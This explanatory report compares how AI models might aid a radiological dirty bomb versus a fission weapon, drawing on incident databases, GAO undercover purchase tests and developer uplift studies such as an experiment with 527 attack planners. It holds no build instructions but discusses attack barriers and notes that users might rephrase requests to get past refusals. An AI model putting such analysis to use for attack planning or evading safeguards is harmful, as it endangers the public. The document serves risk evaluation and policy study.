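# Does AI help with radiological dirty bombs differently from fission weapons?

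## How a dirty bomb differs from a fission weapon, and what AI could change

A radiological dispersal device, or dirty bomb, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A fission weapon explodes through a nuclear chain reaction, in which the splitting of some atoms sets off the splitting of many more. States hold fission weapons, and a terrorist group could in principle improvise a cruder one, which specialists call an improvised nuclear device. A nuclear explosion is millions of times more powerful than a dirty bomb, according to the *Backgrounder on Dirty Bombs* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian radioactive material.

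Building a dirty bomb presents quite different obstacles from building a fission weapon, although policymakers usually group both under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). AI developers use the same category when they ask whether a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, might help someone carry out a mass-casualty attack. The differences between the two weapons that bear on AI concern access to material, design knowledge, danger to the maker, and the harm done.

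### Obstacles and harms

A fission weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, the fissile materials that can sustain a chain reaction. Terrorists cannot make these themselves. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism* (2024) reports that 22 countries possess such material and concludes that states control almost all of it, along with almost all the expertise in weapon design. To get the material, a group would need a state's complicity, a lapse in its controls or the failure of the state itself. Most of the material sits behind armed guards and fortified barriers (Case Lackner and Kara, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance*, 2025).

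A dirty bomb needs only a radioactive source, which is radioactive material made for medicine, industry or research. Most sources cannot fuel a fission weapon. In the United States, the NRC and its partner states administer more than 22,000 licences for radioactive material, but the NRC says the vast majority of that material would be no use in a dirty bomb. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Protection and Security of Radiation Sources* reports that about 1,400 licensees hold more than 77,000 sources that pose enough risk for the government to track. Controls elsewhere are often weak. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that scores countries on nuclear security, found that 147 countries have a regulator for radioactive sources, but only 76 countries with sources have a basic legal duty in effect to protect them from theft.

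Even for a fission weapon, material is a bigger obstacle than knowledge. The National Academies' *Nuclear Terrorism Threats* (2024), a chapter of the same study, found that the most significant barrier to an improvised nuclear device is getting enough fissile material, and that expertise matters less. The engineering is still hard, and the committee expected such a device to be unreliable, with a low and unpredictable yield. A dirty bomb takes much less technical knowledge. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Dirty Bombs*, an older explainer, says that building one takes not much more expertise than building a conventional bomb, and that the radioactive material is again the hardest part. Material is therefore the main obstacle to both weapons, but a far lower one for a dirty bomb.

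Either project could kill the person attempting it. An improvised nuclear device would be more prone to accidental detonation than a state's weapon. The danger from a dirty bomb starts earlier, with the radioactive source. Unshielded, the strongest sources can permanently injure someone in close contact within minutes and kill within an hour, according to the National Academies' *Managing the Risks and Benefits of Radioactive Sources* (2024). The danger is greater for people who don't know what they are handling. In 1987, two men looking for scrap metal in Goiânia, Brazil, took an abandoned medical device without knowing that it held a radioactive source. The source broke open, and four people died of radiation sickness.

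The two weapons differ most in the harm they could cause. The National Academies estimate that an improvised nuclear device in a major city could kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Most dirty bombs would not release enough radiation to kill anyone or cause severe illness, and the NRC expects the conventional explosive to hurt more people than the radioactive material. In 2024, the National Academies judged that terrorists are more likely to use a dirty bomb than a nuclear weapon or an improvised nuclear device, but that a dirty bomb's risk to lives is "dramatically lower". The committee reasoned mainly from the barriers to each weapon; real attacks are too rare to give a reliable rate.

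The NRC calls a dirty bomb a weapon of mass disruption because its main effects are contamination, clean-up and fear. Radioactive material becomes less dangerous as it spreads out, but it stays where it lands until it decays or somebody removes it. Authorities might have to close several city blocks during a long and expensive clean-up, and people might stay away afterwards out of distrust. After the Goiânia accident, officials had to monitor more than 112,000 people, and the clean-up took three years and tens of millions of dollars. In 2019 a contractor removing a radioactive source from a research building in Washington State accidentally released a small amount of its contents. Thirteen people received low doses of radiation, more than 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move out, and the government projected a final bill above $100 million. A deliberate release would also cause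 the dread that terrorists intend.

### Two opposed predictions about AI

AI's contribution to such a project is usually called uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other public tools such as web search. A chatbot that repeats what any search engine would find gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes generative uplift, where the model helps to make a plan from scratch, from revisionist uplift, where it helps to improve an existing plan. A model might be good at one and poor at the other.

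Not everyone uses "uplift" this way. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting usages. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, have applied the term to any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute reserved "uplift studies" for work on how bad actors might use AI to do harm. OpenAI has used the word for differences between one version of a model and the next, which involves no human user. Two reports of "uplift" may therefore refer to different measurements.

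One prediction is that AI adds little to a dirty bomb because design was never the obstacle. If building one takes little more expertise than a conventional bomb, and an attacker could find that expertise without AI, a chatbot has almost nothing to contribute. The remaining obstacles are physical: the attacker must obtain a radioactive source, survive handling it and avoid arrest. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, used similar reasoning when it judged language models more likely to help terrorists with chemical and biological weapons than with nuclear or radiological ones, because nuclear technology is intricate and radiological material is hard to acquire. It also acknowledged that experts disagree about how much the models help at all.

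*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) provides the fullest support for the physical half of the argument. It draws on a year of gathering expert opinion through interviews, a survey and a workshop. The experts held that AI cannot produce fissile material or replace hands-on skill. Many added that a person who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably couldn't carry out the answers. Bajema and Zarka allowed that this could change as AI combines with robotics. However, their study covered nuclear, biological and chemical weapons but not radiological ones. The claim about hands-on skill is strongest for work that takes years of practice, and a dirty bomb is much simpler than anything they examined.

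The opposite prediction is that AI matters more for dirty bombs, because the other barriers are easier to overcome. Even perfect guidance on a fission weapon would be worth very little to a novice, who would still have no fissile material. A novice with equally good guidance on a dirty bomb would face fewer and lower remaining barriers. This argument draws on the National Academies' finding that the technical barriers to a dirty bomb are much lower than those to any nuclear device, and that the material is more available and often less secure, though they were not discussing chatbots at that point.

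Both arguments rest on the premise that a dirty bomb is technically simple, but they differ on who would find it simple. A trained engineer may need no help, but a person with one college course in the subject may misunderstand the hazards, leave out a step or give up. A patient AI tutor could change the outcome for some of these people if ignorance is what stops many of them, but it would change little if nearly all of them fail because they can't get a radioactive source. General reasoning can't determine which is the case.

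The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, agrees in its *Research Update* (2026) that access to high-quality nuclear material is the principal bottleneck for a malicious actor, ahead of hazardous knowledge. It also says AI might help such an actor get past physical and logistical barriers, for instance by gathering scattered public information about how facilities work. Case Lackner and Kara reached much the same view, but they drew on the same series of workshops, which the Forum funded, so the two documents reflect one body of expert opinion. Some of the experts doubted that the newest models add much, since sifting large amounts of data is not a new ability. Case Lackner and Kara also noted that the concern extends to sites holding high-activity radioactive sources, but excluded those sites to keep their project small. Discussion of AI and physical security has so far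 focused mostly on nuclear material, which is better guarded.

### A worked example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows how the two predictions relate. It assumes that an attack succeeds only if the attacker obtains the material, knows enough to use it and delivers the weapon. The chance that one attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of these three stages. All the numbers below are invented and are not estimates of real risk.

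| | Fission weapon | Dirty bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of obtaining material | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Chance of knowing enough | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Chance of delivery | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of success | 0.000025 | 0.005 |
| Chance of success if AI doubles the knowledge term | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| Added chance | 0.000025 | 0.005 |
| Deaths if the attack succeeds | 100,000 | 10 |
| Added expected deaths per attempt | 2.5 | 0.05 |

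Doubling the knowledge term doubles the chance of success for both weapons, so in relative terms AI helps equally with each. The added probability is 200 times larger for the dirty bomb, however, because its chance of success starts much higher. Multiplying each added probability by the deaths from a successful attack reverses the order, with AI adding 2.5 expected deaths per attempt for the fission weapon and 0.05 for the dirty bomb, a ratio of 50 to 1. With these figures, AI adds more expected harm per attempt for the fission weapon on any measure by which one fission explosion is more than 200 times as bad as one dirty bomb, and more for the dirty bomb if the ratio is lower.

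The first prediction concerns one cell of the table, the dirty bomb's knowledge term. If design was never the obstacle, that term is already close to 1 and AI cannot double it. If the term is 0.9 instead of 0.2, and AI gives perfect knowledge of both weapons, the dirty bomb's chance of success rises by about 11 percent, from 0.0225 to 0.025. The fission weapon's chance rises twentyfold, from 0.000025 to 0.0005. The added probability is still about five times larger for the dirty bomb, 0.0025 against 0.000475. So AI can add little to a dirty bomb's chance of success in relative terms and still add more dirty bombs than fission weapons. Much of the disagreement may depend on whether a writer means the relative or the absolute increase.

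The example is flawed because its stages are not independent. A group that has obtained fissile material has probably had help from a state or an insider, and the same helper may bring expertise. If so, the group's knowledge term would be well above 0.05, leaving less room for AI to raise it. An employee with lawful access to a radioactive source also has experience handling one. Gupta and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by telling their expert reviewers to rate each stage of a plan as if the earlier stages had succeeded, which is the kind of figure needed to multiply the stages together. But the reviewers were still rating a novice's plan, and the people who get past the first stage may not be novices.

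AI might also change more than one row of the table, if the Frontier Model Forum is right about physical barriers. It might change the number of attempts too, which the table does not include. The National Academies worried that technical information online could encourage groups to seek nuclear material, and a persuasive chatbot could do the same even if its advice was bad.

The last weakness is that counting only deaths leaves out most of what a dirty bomb does. US agencies disagree about which harms to count, according to *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The National Nuclear Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security office that deals with weapons of mass destruction both include economic and social damage when they assess the risk, and the Homeland Security office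 thinks direct radiation casualties are unlikely. The NRC bases its security rules on prompt deaths and certain health effects from radiation. GAO sides with the first two and calls socioeconomic damage the most substantial effect of a dirty bomb. A count of deaths alone would leave out the 2019 accident in Washington State, which killed no one but was projected to cost more than $100 million.

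## What the record of plots, thefts and source controls shows

### Plots and thefts

Real cases can replace a few of the invented numbers above. The fullest count of radiological plots comes from POICN (Profiles of Incidents Involving CBRN and Non-State Actors), a database of attempts by groups and individuals outside government. Gupta and colleagues found 42 radiological plots in it with an apparent intent to release material. Three of them, about 7 percent, led to actual use, and the worst caused 50 casualties. Chemical and biological plotters in the same database got further.

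| Type of plot | Plots | Led to use | Share | Caused 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 | 55% | 11 |
| Biological | 89 | 23 | 26% | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 | 7% | 0 |

The gap between radiological plots and the other two kinds is probably not due to chance, even with so few cases. It fits the view that radioactive material is hard to get, but the totals don't show why the other 39 plots failed. Some plotters may never have found a source, others may have lost interest, and police may have been watching some from the start.

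The three uses were not necessarily dirty bombs, since POICN covers any use of radioactive material by a non-state actor. That probably explains why Breaking Defense's opinion article *Overlooking the obvious* (2026) can say that no radiological terrorist attack has yet occurred. Gupta and colleagues also excluded vague plots, such as those where police found only a laptop with suspicious information, which makes the share of cases leading to use look higher. They excluded people who held a weapon only to threaten others with it, too. Some of those people had presumably obtained material, so the count may understate how often acquisition succeeds.

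Three successes in 42 attempts is a weak basis for a rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1.5 to 19.5 percent, and it accounts for chance but not for plots that nobody discovered. Most of those presumably came to nothing, so the true success rate is probably lower than 7 percent. The absence of any attack with 100 casualties is also weaker evidence than it looks, because even if 7 percent of attempts caused that many, there would be none in 42 attempts about one time in twenty.

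For fission weapons, Gupta and colleagues used a different dataset, MORC (Radiological and Nuclear Materials Out of Regulatory Control), which the University of Maryland holds and does not publish. The 2017 version lists 23 known thefts or unauthorised transfers of high-threat nuclear material. Authorities recovered the material in all but four cases (17 percent). With so few cases, the confidence interval is again wide, from about 5 to 39 percent.

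The 17 percent does not mean that nuclear plots succeed more often than radiological ones, because POICN starts counting when someone forms a plan, whereas MORC starts once material has left its proper place, a step that almost nobody manages. Someone who has the material would also still need to do much more work to make a weapon.

MORC's recovery rate is probably too high as well. Authorities often learn of a theft because they find the material, so in most of the thefts they never hear about, the material is still missing. Adding ten unnoticed thefts to the count would lower the rate from 83 percent to 58 percent.

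The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, has much larger numbers. Its Incident and Trafficking Database recorded 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025 in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), 359 of these, nearly 8 percent, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use. Another 68 percent probably were not, and the IAEA could not determine the intent behind the remaining 24 percent.

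The same database includes 730 thefts and attempted thefts, as Environment Africa Magazine (2026) reported from the IAEA's release. Even if all 359 suspicious incidents were among them, the other 371 would have no likely link to trafficking or malicious use. Like the scrap collectors in Goiânia, many of the thieves may not have wanted radioactive material.

BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024) explains that these totals combine nuclear material with other radioactive material. Even the nuclear category is broader than fissile material, because most uranium cannot fuel a weapon without enrichment. MORC's 23 cases are therefore a better guide to fissile material, and the IAEA's 730 thefts mostly reflect everything else. The two datasets follow different rules and cover different periods, but those differences don't easily explain a gap of about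 30 to one. The gap supports the common view that radioactive sources go missing far more often than bomb material.

Yearly changes in reported incidents are less informative. Participating states reported 147 incidents in 2024 and 236 in 2025, but the IAEA attributes the rise to late reports of older incidents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025. A state may report few incidents because its security is good or because it isn't looking for them. The IAEA also publishes only combined figures, so Pashby (2026) had to get the British number in *8 instances of radioactive material incidents in the UK since 2015* from the Home Office.

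### Undercover tests of source controls

Someone who wants a source could try to buy one instead of stealing it. GAO has sent undercover investigators to test whether an illegitimate buyer could do this in the United States. In 2007, they secured agreements to buy a dangerous quantity. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) describes three further attempts, two of which regulators stopped. In the third, the investigators got a licence and commitments from sellers to supply a dangerous quantity. In 2022, GAO reported that its investigators had bought material from two vendors. They refused the shipments at delivery, and the material was returned safely to the senders. GAO says the amount in one such purchase could cause billions of dollars in socioeconomic costs if someone dispersed it.

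These results suggest that material for a dirty bomb is easier to get than the POICN figures indicate. However, there were too few attempts to estimate a success rate, and GAO's investigators were professionals with their agency's support. A novice might have given up or attracted suspicion. The investigators also didn't have to handle the material, so the attempts didn't test how dangerous that would be.

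The NRC has fixed part of the problem. In 2019 it tightened its guidance on vetting unfamiliar licence applicants, and GAO now treats its recommendation on this as implemented. A broader rule on source security failed in March 2024, when the commissioners split two to two, and the NRC had taken no further action on it by March 2026. The NRC has also postponed its work on security features for licences and now expects to finish that work in early 2027.

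GAO reported in 2024 that the NRC had not implemented 11 of the 18 recommendations GAO had made since 2012 to reduce the risk of a dirty bomb. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), a letter to the NRC's chairman, reports that the agency has implemented none of GAO's priority recommendations since May 2025. The same letter shows that the NRC implemented all the recommendations GAO had made five years earlier, so the agency does not generally ignore GAO. GAO has also asked Congress to act. A House bill from February 2025 would require the NRC to consider socioeconomic damage, but it had not advanced a year later.

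The NRC thinks the system is sounder than GAO does. It has cited a 2018 federal task force that found no significant gaps in source security beyond those agencies were already addressing. That finding came before the 2022 purchases. After the 2024 vote, the NRC also pointed to a notice reminding licensees that they must verify a buyer's licence before any transfer.

The NRC's *Modernizing Requirements Relating to Physical Protection of Category 1 and Category 2* (2026) proposes ending or relaxing several security requirements for the larger radioactive sources, which have the strictest protection. The NRC argues that these requirements overlap with others that would remain, and that one of the periodic checks has never led a licensee to withdraw anyone's access. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the agency's rulemaking, lists 31 March 2027 as the date for the final rule.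 If the changes weaken security, a dirty bomb could become easier to make for reasons unrelated to AI.

### The case that states are the main risk

These figures all concern people outside government. Potter, Bidgood and Notte argue in *Why the World Should Still Worry About Dirty Bombs* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023) that states pose the main radiological risk. At least five states have shown interest in radiological weapons, and four actively pursued them. Iraq, the Soviet Union and the United States tested them several times, but none deployed them. The idea is as old as the atomic bomb. An early government report listed radiological weapons first among three possible military uses of fission, according to an article by Bidgood and two co-authors for the European Leadership Network.

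Potter and colleagues think states may return to radiological weapons because the taboo against nuclear weapons is weakening and relations between the great powers are worsening. A government that can't afford nuclear weapons might see a radiological weapon as a cheaper substitute, and international law does not prohibit one. The history can also support the opposite conclusion. Three states had the scientists, material and test results but still decided against deployment, which suggests they did not find the weapons very useful.

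In November 2026, US media reported intelligence that Iran was developing plans to set off a dirty bomb in Washington. White House officials said there was no credible threat, and Iran denied the allegation, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Trump Sounds Off On Iran Dirty Bomb Report* (2026). Ruiz (2026), in *What is a dirty bomb?*, described the alleged plan more cautiously as a reported effort to explore an attack. The public evidence is too thin to count this as a plot.

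If Potter and colleagues are right, a novice with a chatbot is a small part of the radiological threat. A government with its own nuclear scientists has little need of a chatbot's advice, so safeguards on commercial models would hardly slow it down. But their argument is about which actors are most dangerous, and AI could still increase the smaller danger from terrorists. The two threats could also overlap if a state gave a radioactive source to a group it sponsored. The group would not have to obtain the material itself, and its lack of knowledge would matter more.

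### Attackers who have used AI

No publicly known radiological plot appears to have involved AI as of early December 2026. But the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, has identified at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Its October 2026 review, *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, concentrates on planning and operations, not propaganda. In one recent case, police suspected a Montreal teenager of planning a school attack, allegedly with some help from AI.

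Most of the other well-known examples involve conventional weapons. Police described the January 2025 Cybertruck explosion in Las Vegas as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to build an explosive device, according to Breaking Defense. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) reports that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI in its combat and daily operations. Help with explosives is somewhat relevant to dirty bombs, which usually contain an explosive, but it doesn't provide a radioactive source.

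Researchers who expect AI to enable worse attacks have mostly considered weapons other than dirty bombs. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* makes nine testable predictions about how such an attack might happen, which cover cyber, biological and chemical attacks but not radiological ones.

The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that AI doesn't help with dirty bombs. Radiological plots are rare, and chatbots have been in wide use for only about four years. Investigators would also have to recover a suspect's conversations and make them public, so cases where a chatbot helped or refused a plotter might go unrecorded.

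### Why the record cannot measure AI's effect

The record shows more about how people acquire radioactive sources than about how they handle them. People have stolen sources, and GAO's investigators showed that buying them was possible too. Some thieves already have access. In April 2019, police and the FBI arrested a technician in Arizona who had stolen radioactive devices from his workplace. He intended to release the material at a shopping mall, according to a court filing that HSToday cites. The arrest stopped him. An AI model could have done little to help him get a source or handle it, because he already had one and had experience around radioactive equipment.

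There is much less evidence on handling. None of these datasets records how many would-be attackers were injured or gave up out of fear, and the POICN totals do not separate them from those who never found a source.

Better records would help only up to a point, because there are few cases. Suppose AI doubled the share of radiological plots that lead to use, from 7 percent to 14 percent. A researcher would need about 300 plots with AI and another 300 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that change by the usual statistical standard. POICN has only 42 radiological plots. The problem is worse for fission weapons, because there are only 23 known cases of missing material and no known terrorist nuclear explosion.

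Even with 600 plots, comparing success rates might give the wrong answer. People who ask a chatbot for help may be less skilled than those who don't, so they could fail more often even if the advice was useful. AI could also encourage more people to try, and if most of these newcomers were incompetent, the success rate would fall while the number of attacks rose. Separating these effects would require comparing similar people with and without access to a model, which researchers can do only in an experiment where nobody carries out the plan.

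## What tests of AI models have found

AI developers have published few experiments on radiological or nuclear plots that compare people who have a model with people who lack it. Most of their tests ask experts to judge a model's answers. In tests reported in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), nine radiological and nuclear specialists held 42 conversations with a version of o1 that had no training to refuse dangerous requests. They rated 32 conversations low risk and 10 medium. Four had initially looked high risk, but other experts reviewed them and lowered the ratings. The version with safeguards refused all the worrying prompts, and OpenAI rated it low risk.

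OpenAI concluded that this version could not meaningfully help anyone develop a radiological or nuclear weapon, but it scored the two together, so the ten medium ratings could concern dirty bombs, fission weapons or both. The o1 model scored 70 percent on a set of 87 difficult multiple-choice questions that also covered both subjects. OpenAI used no classified information and acknowledged that a full assessment would need the US Department of Energy's involvement. That department's National Nuclear Security Administration has worked with Anthropic to test Claude models. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), an official at the agency said such testing concerns "nuclear or radiological risks", while Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* describes an assessment of nuclear proliferation risks.

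Some developers report no tests for either weapon. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports no radiological or nuclear evaluation and cites strong controls against proliferation as a reason the risk of misuse is low. That reasoning applies better to fissile material than to radioactive sources, which many countries protect poorly. The preparedness chapters of Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* cover chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control, but not radiological or nuclear weapons.

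Google DeepMind has also published findings, though only in outline. Its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that the model knew enough about some CBRN scenarios to reach an early alert threshold, but does not name the weapons involved. Three months later, the company had experts try to extract information from Gemini 3 Pro that would help an attacker more than the web could. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes minimal uplift in all four domains. On radiological questions, as on chemical and biological ones, the model mostly saved time by pulling together public information, and its answers lacked usable detail. Its nuclear answers were generally accurate and specific enough to act on, but contained little that was new.

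On that evidence, Gemini 3 Pro gave better nuclear answers than radiological ones but not much uplift in either. Outside evaluators gave its potential for misuse a single rating across both domains, "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) places the next version below the CBRN alert threshold but gives only one result for the whole category.

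### An experiment with 527 planners

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger experiment and reported results separately for each domain. They list ten earlier uplift studies with human participants, nine of which dealt wholly or mainly with biology. The tenth, a 2024 trial by Anthropic with 30 people, combined the CBRN domains. Gupta and colleagues are from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, an outside firm that had already tested one of Amazon's models. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes that earlier test, which covered only biology.

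The organisers invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered and 527 produced usable attack plans on paper. Radiological planners had to have taken at least one college course that touched on radiation, but could not have finished a degree in physics or a related subject. Gupta and colleagues wanted people who could plausibly act on a model's advice but didn't already know it. They excluded experts because the test in safety frameworks is whether a model enables people who would otherwise pose no credible threat.

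Within each domain, the organisers divided the planners into three groups. One planned for six hours with an ordinary search engine, and another for six hours with a pre-release AI model. The third used only the search engine on its first day, then returned for four hours to revise its plans with the model. To measure generative uplift in the radiological domain, the researchers compared 35 people who had the model from the start with 85 who began without it. To measure revisionist uplift, they compared 43 people's plans before and after they used the model to revise them.

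At least two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. The technical experts judged the science and engineering. The operational experts, who had backgrounds in terrorism research, policing, intelligence or the military, judged whether the planner could carry out the practical steps and avoid the authorities. Largely the same technical experts graded the radiological and nuclear plans, so a stricter panel is unlikely to explain differences between those ratings.

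A domain counted as showing material uplift only if the model improved at least one measure of plan quality by a statistically significant amount, after correction for multiple comparisons, and by at least 10 percent of that measure's scale. For estimated chance of success, which runs from 0 to 100 percent, that means a gain of at least 10 percentage points. The improvement had to meet both thresholds for plans written from scratch and for revised plans.

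Gupta and colleagues report that only the radiological domain met this standard. However, in their written results they describe significant generative uplift on technical measures and don't mention revisionist uplift for radiological plans. They also cite only generative uplift when they recommend investigating the radiological result. One measure that passed in both comparisons would be enough to meet the standard, and there may have been one, but they don't identify it in the text. The generative finding is therefore better supported than the claim that the model met the full standard.

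The revisionist comparison is also flawed because nobody revised a plan without the model, so an improvement on the second day could come partly from four more hours of work. The generative comparison avoids this problem because both sides had six hours.

The experts' estimates of the chance of delivery differed by domain. For a nuclear plan, delivery meant obtaining fissile material and moving it to another country. The figures in this table are averages for plans made with the model's help.

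| Domain | Technical experts, new plans | Technical experts, revised plans | Operational experts, new plans | Operational experts, revised plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 12% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| Biological | 7% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Radiological | 28% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 9% | 14% | 14% |

Gupta and colleagues averaged each panel's figures for new and revised plans, then reported the lower of the two panels' averages. This gave headline chances of 23 percent for radiological plans and 8 percent for nuclear ones. The gap is smaller in the operational ratings, which are 25 percent for radiological plans and 14 percent for nuclear ones.

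Operational experts thought radiological plans were about as likely to succeed as biological ones. Radiological plans stood out only in the technical ratings, which fits the view that a dirty bomb is technically simpler than the alternatives. Even in those ratings, the experts gave new plans a 28 percent chance of success and revised plans only 17 percent. The people who wrote the revised plans began without the model and may have kept mistakes it would have helped them avoid, but different people wrote the new plans, so the gap could have other causes.

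Good instructions alone did not produce uplift. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 68 percent of radiological plans, 69 percent of chemical plans and 26 percent of nuclear plans. If novices needed only high-quality advice, the chemical result should have resembled the radiological one, but the chemical domain showed no material uplift.

The radiological result is evidence against the prediction that a chatbot would be almost no help with a dirty bomb. People with some relevant education and a search engine wrote technically weaker plans than similar people with the model. But the result concerns only the quality of written plans, so radioactive material could still be the main obstacle.

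### Problems with comparing the radiological and nuclear results

The nuclear planners had to work out how to obtain fissile material for one weapon and smuggle it across a border, but not how to design, build or use the weapon. The radiological planners had to cover an attack from obtaining the material to releasing it. The experiment therefore tested most of the dirty bomb column in the worked example with invented numbers, but little more than the first row of the fission weapon column.

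Gupta and colleagues chose this task because they regard theft and smuggling as the main nuclear risk from a non-expert, which is reasonable if obtaining material is the biggest barrier. Their finding of no nuclear uplift therefore does not show whether AI helps with weapon design. Adding the missing stages would have lowered the 8 percent estimate, because a plan would have had more ways to fail, but it might have increased the uplift if the model explained those stages well.

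The nuclear planners also had an imaginary budget of $75,000, against $7,500 for the radiological planners. A larger budget should make success easier, so it can't explain why nuclear plans scored lower. The entry requirements might explain part of the gap, because every radiological planner had taken a relevant course, while nuclear planners needed no scientific education. Gupta and colleagues argue that a basic nuclear course teaches little about weapons and nothing about smuggling. But someone with a scientific background may still be better at questioning a chatbot and spotting its errors.

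The uplift rule made a nuclear finding less likely. New nuclear plans written with the model's help averaged only 8 percent on the technical experts' estimate of delivery, so a gain of 10 percentage points on that measure was impossible. A rise from 4 to 8 percent would have doubled the chance of success and still failed the test. The nuclear domain could have qualified on another measure, such as the accuracy of one stage. But a rule based on percentage points makes uplift easier to find where success is already fairly likely, because it measures the absolute increase. That increase was also larger for dirty bombs in the earlier calculation.

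The definition of success also differed. For the radiological plans, it meant exposing at least 100 people to dangerous radiation, not killing them. Experts gave these plans a 21 percent chance of reaching that goal, slightly below their 23 percent chance of delivery. The study's radiological category includes any device or material that harms people through radiation or contamination, so the result may not hold for dirty bombs in particular.

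### Pass marks and realism

Gupta and colleagues tested reliability separately, basing the pass marks on the success rates of past plots. Radiological plans passed easily because they needed only a 7 percent chance of delivery and a 2 percent chance of reaching the casualty goal. Nuclear plans needed 17 percent and failed.

The nuclear plans scored 8 percent, which fell short of the nuclear pass mark of 17 percent but would have met the radiological mark of 7 percent. The radiological plans would still have passed with the nuclear mark, and even with a mark at the top of the historical rate's confidence interval. The nuclear failure is less certain, because 8 percent is above the bottom of the nuclear confidence interval.

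The reliability test also measures a level of success, not a gain from AI. A plan written with only a search engine could exceed 7 percent, so neither the reliability result nor the headline figures of 23 and 8 percent can establish uplift on their own. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by requiring a domain to pass the uplift test as well before they conclude that a model has crossed the overall threshold. They show the gains in a chart of differences between the groups but don't give the sizes in their written results.

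The experts' estimates don't match the record of real plots very well. Their 23 percent estimate for novices' radiological plans is more than three times the share of known radiological plots that led to use, while their 11 percent estimate for chemical plans is only a fifth of the historical share. The chemical estimate may be lower because the planners had to aim for at least 100 casualties, while many real plotters attempted something simpler. If so, the radiological estimate looks even more inflated, since those planners had an ambitious goal too.

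One possible reason is that experts were judging written plans, which nobody carried out. A plan can describe how to obtain a radioactive source without showing that anyone would hand it over, and can include precautions that a frightened novice would not follow. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are projections, which they consider unavoidable because no ethical study could let people attempt the attacks. They call for better substitutes that would narrow the gap between a plan and its execution. The experiment provides little evidence on whether an untrained person could get a source or survive handling it.

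The six-hour time limit creates another difficulty, because if a model mainly saves time, people who have it will write better plans in six hours even if people without it could catch up in a few weeks. Gupta and colleagues told the technical experts that a real attacker might have months and that they shouldn't mark down a plan just for being brief. But the experts still had to lower the score when a crucial step was missing, and a planner who ran out of time might well leave one out.

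This could help reconcile the Amazon result with Google DeepMind's finding that Gemini 3 Pro offered minimal radiological uplift, mostly by saving time. The same help might look minor to an expert comparing answers with the web and substantial in a six-hour exercise. The models also differed, so the results may also reflect a real difference in ability. An experiment that gave both groups several weeks would help distinguish between these explanations.

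### The retest and Amazon's related report

Amazon's involvement is a reason for more caution about some results than others. Gupta and colleagues don't name the model, but they describe changes to its core training, which implies that Amazon developed it. A developer has an interest in finding its model safe, so the report of radiological uplift is more credible because it goes against that interest. Blinded grading and rules set in advance also limited how much the researchers could shape the outcome. The findings of no uplift in the other domains, and the success of the later safeguards, deserve more independent checking.

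After the experiment, the developers trained the model on examples aimed at the kinds of help that had caused concern and updated its content moderation system. Gupta and colleagues report that in a follow-up test under the same framework, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. They don't give the number of people in the retest, their scores or the size of the change. The retest supports the claim that safeguards can reduce radiological help, but it doesn't show how well they withstand deliberate evasion. If the model simply refused more requests, it would offer less uplift in an experiment, but a determined user might rephrase a request or switch to another model.

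A separate Amazon report, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), gives a very similar result. Nemesys Insights tested Nova 2.0 Lite with nearly 800 participants. The model improved the scientific and technical parts of radiological attack plans, while the chemical, biological and nuclear results stayed below the risk threshold. Amazon strengthened its safety filters and monitoring in response, but still judged the model to be below the overall CBRN threshold and safe to release.

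This may be the same experiment. The developer, testing firm and pattern of results match, and the papers share several authors. But neither paper states the connection, and the numbers of participants differ. The larger number could include people whose plans were unusable, or the papers could describe two related studies. Until Amazon clarifies this, the paper by Krishna and colleagues doesn't count as an independent replication of the radiological finding.

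## How AI developers and lawmakers group radiological and nuclear risk

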